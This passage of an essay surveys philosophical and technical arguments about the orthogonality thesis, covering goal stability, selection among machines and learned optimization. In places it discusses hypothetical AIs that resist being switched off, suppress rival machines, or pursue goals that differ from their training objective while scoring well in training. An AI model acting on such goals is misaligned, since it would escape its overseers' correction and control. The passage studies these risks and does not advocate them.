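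Armstrong's best argument, which does not depend on threats, starts with a hypothetical oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect the oracle to a less intelligent system with any goal. That system would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must explain why no such oracle could exist, even though every superintelligent planner must be able to make the same predictions for itself.

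His example of AIXI is less secure. AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns to maximise any reward signal but cannot be run in practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on which abstract computer is used to define it, so intelligence depends on embodiment and the orthogonality thesis is false. This is a fair objection to treating AIXI as a neutral ideal, but it shows that performance depends on the machine, and a critic of the thesis would need to show that performance depends on the goal.

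### Would a general intelligence revise its goals?

Some philosophers accept that an intelligent machine could start with a strange goal but doubt that the machine would keep it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this point against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the argument assumes that we may create a superintelligence beyond our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think these premises are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each: general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, in the first, and instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal, in the second.

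A chess program that plays better than any human is not dangerous, because it considers nothing beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it started to think about its electricity supply or how to get rid of its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think about such things would not also ask whether winning at chess matters. Writers on AI risk assume that a Go program might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, but they do not seem to expect it to realise that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Humans reach conclusions like this and sometimes change their lives as a result.

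Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that something is more important than winning at Go and reject it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If the program values only winning at Go, then "more important" can only mean "leads to more wins", and the thought is false. The program can judge whether another goal would be better only by the goal it already has.

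Sometimes, though, an agent has reason to change its goals. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would agree because changing its goal would result in more paperclips. Bostrom likewise thinks that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it.

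Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be forced to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Bostrom notes that even if objective morality exists, an agent could be superb at working out means to ends and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts.

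Human beings are the main evidence for Müller and Cannon's side. They show that general intelligence can come with the ability to revise one's goals, but they are weaker evidence that it must come with that ability. People seem to judge their desires largely by other desires, as Stanovich's smoker does, and evolution gave them many. A mind with a single goal would have nothing else to judge it by. Häggström also suggests that people change course partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any.

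In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that an intelligent machine's goal would change with its understanding of the world. One reason is that goals depend on concepts, and concepts change. If someone had ordered us in the eighteenth century to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning things release, we would now have to decide what the order meant. A machine told to maximise paperclips would likewise have to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip. His other reason is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would therefore drop any goal its values did not support.

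The first reason is good, and it applies to any mind that learns. The second assumes that a mind will stop wanting a goal if it sees no justification for it, and evolved minds are evidence against this. People who learn that they like sugar because it once signalled scarce energy still like sugar. A related complaint in The Ethics Blog (2022) is that Totschnig projects a human self-image onto future AI.

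The computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees with part of Totschnig's conclusion, but for different reasons. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), she argues that only a perfect reasoner would be guaranteed never to change its goal. Real agents have incomplete models of the world and limited time, so one might change its goal by accident, or settle for a good enough action that happens to alter the goal. But she also thinks an agent with a fixed goal could be very flexible if the goal were as complex as serving humanity, since it could take up paperclip-making and stop when there were enough.

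These arguments all concern whether a goal would last, so they don't refute Armstrong's version of the thesis, which explicitly avoids claiming that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. They matter more for prediction. Häggström, developing a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the thesis holds in a strong form, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There may also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and the one it reaches would depend on where it started.

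### Minds without a clean division

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects two extremes. One is the view, which Taylor associates with the philosopher Nick Land, that all minds converge on the same goal as they become more intelligent. The other is Yudkowsky's claim about how easy it is to combine intelligence with different goals, which Taylor interprets as a claim about program length. On this interpretation, if a general planner takes a million lines of code and a goal takes 500, an agent with that goal should take about 1,000,500 lines, whatever the goal is.

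Taylor thinks that minds do not generally divide into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Suppose someone wants to paint the room at the end of the corridor, then discovers that the house has more rooms than they thought and that the corridor leads somewhere else. They have to reinterpret their wish to fit the actual layout, and there may be no single correct way to do so. Taylor doubts that reasoning alone can settle such cases, because any rule for choosing the best interpretation is itself partly a preference.

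Evolution offers evidence for her view, and the survivor problem doesn't explain that evidence away. If it were easy to give a mind any goal, natural selection might have built animals that wanted descendants above all and planned how to get them. Such animals ought to have done very well, yet evolution produced animals driven by hunger, lust and tenderness instead. Engineers have found something similar in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A system rewarded only for finishing the computer game Minecraft rarely gets anywhere, while one also rewarded for exploring and collecting materials does much better.

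This evidence is suggestive but open to two objections. The claim about ease makes an exception for goals that are hard to achieve, and it is very hard to work out how an action will affect one's number of descendants. Genes also had no way to write the concept of a descendant into a brain whose concepts had yet to develop, whereas a programmer could describe the goal directly. So the evidence counts against the claim for minds that grow through selection or training, as today's AI systems do, but we can infer little from it about minds that someone designs from scratch.

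Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and her thesis does little to rule one out. But if the thesis is right, the likely goals of a superintelligence are harder to predict and to choose in advance.

### The cost of flexibility

The AI researcher Beren Millidge addresses exchange, which he calls orthogonality at runtime. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes planners whose goal is a separate part that someone could replace. But planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train systems that work more like stored-value learners. These systems need less computation but are much harder to redirect, and some never learn facts that did not affect the reward.

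A courier who always delivers to one address can learn a single route, but one who might be sent anywhere needs a map of the whole city and may never use most of it. Millidge concludes that fully flexible agents are one extreme of a trade-off and that we should not expect them by default.

This fits what we know of animals. Rats plan while a task is new and act from habit after long practice, and reflexes persist where speed matters most. It explains rigid animal behaviour better than the idea that intelligence needs its original goals, since it predicts flexibility wherever the benefits justify the resources required. Readers of the essay objected that the thesis was always about which designs are possible, and Millidge agreed to move the distinction from a footnote into the main text. One reader remarked that models trained on human text can pursue any goal that a person might plausibly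 have. If so, training on varied material may provide much of the map as a by-product, and flexibility may take fewer extra resources than it does in an animal.

### Selection among machines

Evolution might also act on artificial minds directly. In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas imagines several superintelligent machines that make paperclips. An error leaves one of them with no goal except survival. It gradually displaces the others because it no longer wastes resources on paperclips. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil will eventually fall and stay down.

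The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* offers a more careful version. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not make a mind kind. But it disputes the expectation that a machine which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay attached to a trivial goal. Such a machine would have to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its scientific picture of the world changes, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursued capability for its own sake. The author expects the machines that win this competition to value intelligence itself.

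The essay uses people as its supporting example. A primate's urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the early universe, which suggests that simple drives broaden as a mind becomes more capable. This reasonably describes some human lives, but Las Vegas, which the author also mentions, shows that intelligence can serve an old drive without broadening it much. More capable people do report more interest in ideas, though they may just enjoy what they are good at.

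How quickly selection would work depends on how much a useless goal slows growth. Suppose one machine increases its resources by 10% a year, and a rival spends a hundredth of its growth on paperclips and so grows by 9.9%. After a century the rival is still 91% as large as the first machine, and after a thousand years 40% as large. The paperclip maker could avoid even this loss by making no paperclips until it had no competitors left. The essay concedes that the machine could do this, but doubts that its motives would survive so long a wait.

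Berglas thinks the strongest objection is that a machine with a trivial goal might win early and then prevent any competition, but replies that keeping control forever would demand constant thought. That is true, but a machine can think hard about how to make paperclips, and without rivals little would select against that goal. Machines can also check copies of themselves for errors far more reliably than animals can, which would make accidents like the one Berglas imagines less common.

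One reader pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, so competition may not favour intelligence. Competition among machines would probably make some goals more common than others, which is a good argument against the claim that all goals are equally likely. But it doesn't rule out any combination of intelligence and goals, and it gives no reason to expect that the common goals would include concern for people.

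### Evolution as a training process

Other writers use evolution to argue that a mind need not want what it was selected for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Engineers train a system by searching for one that scores well on some objective. The system they find may itself plan towards a goal, and that goal may differ from the engineers' objective while still producing good scores during training. Similarly, natural selection favoured human brains that left more descendants, but people pursue food, love and status, and many use contraception.

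This argument and step 4 draw on different aspects of the same history, and both can be true. Bostrom's critics stress that our evolved drives stayed with us, while Hubinger and colleagues stress that those drives stopped tracking fitness when conditions changed. The comparison does not show that any goal can accompany intelligence, because it concerns which goals a particular process produces. Its main lesson is that the objective that selects a mind can be a poor guide to what that mind will want in new surroundings.

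Critics dispute how well the comparison fits AI. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution selected genes, which set up a brain that learned from its own rewards. On his view, training an AI corresponds to a person's learning during their lifetime, and people do tend to value what their brains rewarded. Jacob Cannell argued the same year that humans are a success by evolution's standard, since there are more than eight billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Kaj Sotala objected that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a target that people could have adopted or failed to adopt.

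Pope's objection is the most important for AI, because training adjusts a network's parameters directly and engineers can test the result and train again, while evolution worked through a genome and could not look ahead. This weakens the case that trained systems will stray as far from their objective as humans strayed from fitness. Cannell's objection is weaker, because the size of the human population partly reflects conditions before reliable contraception, and births have since fallen sharply. Neither objection shows that a system's goals will closely match the objective that shaped them. A person's learned values also change when their surroundings do, and the language models that behaved well on near-copies of a test and badly elsewhere show that training can leave the same kind of gap.
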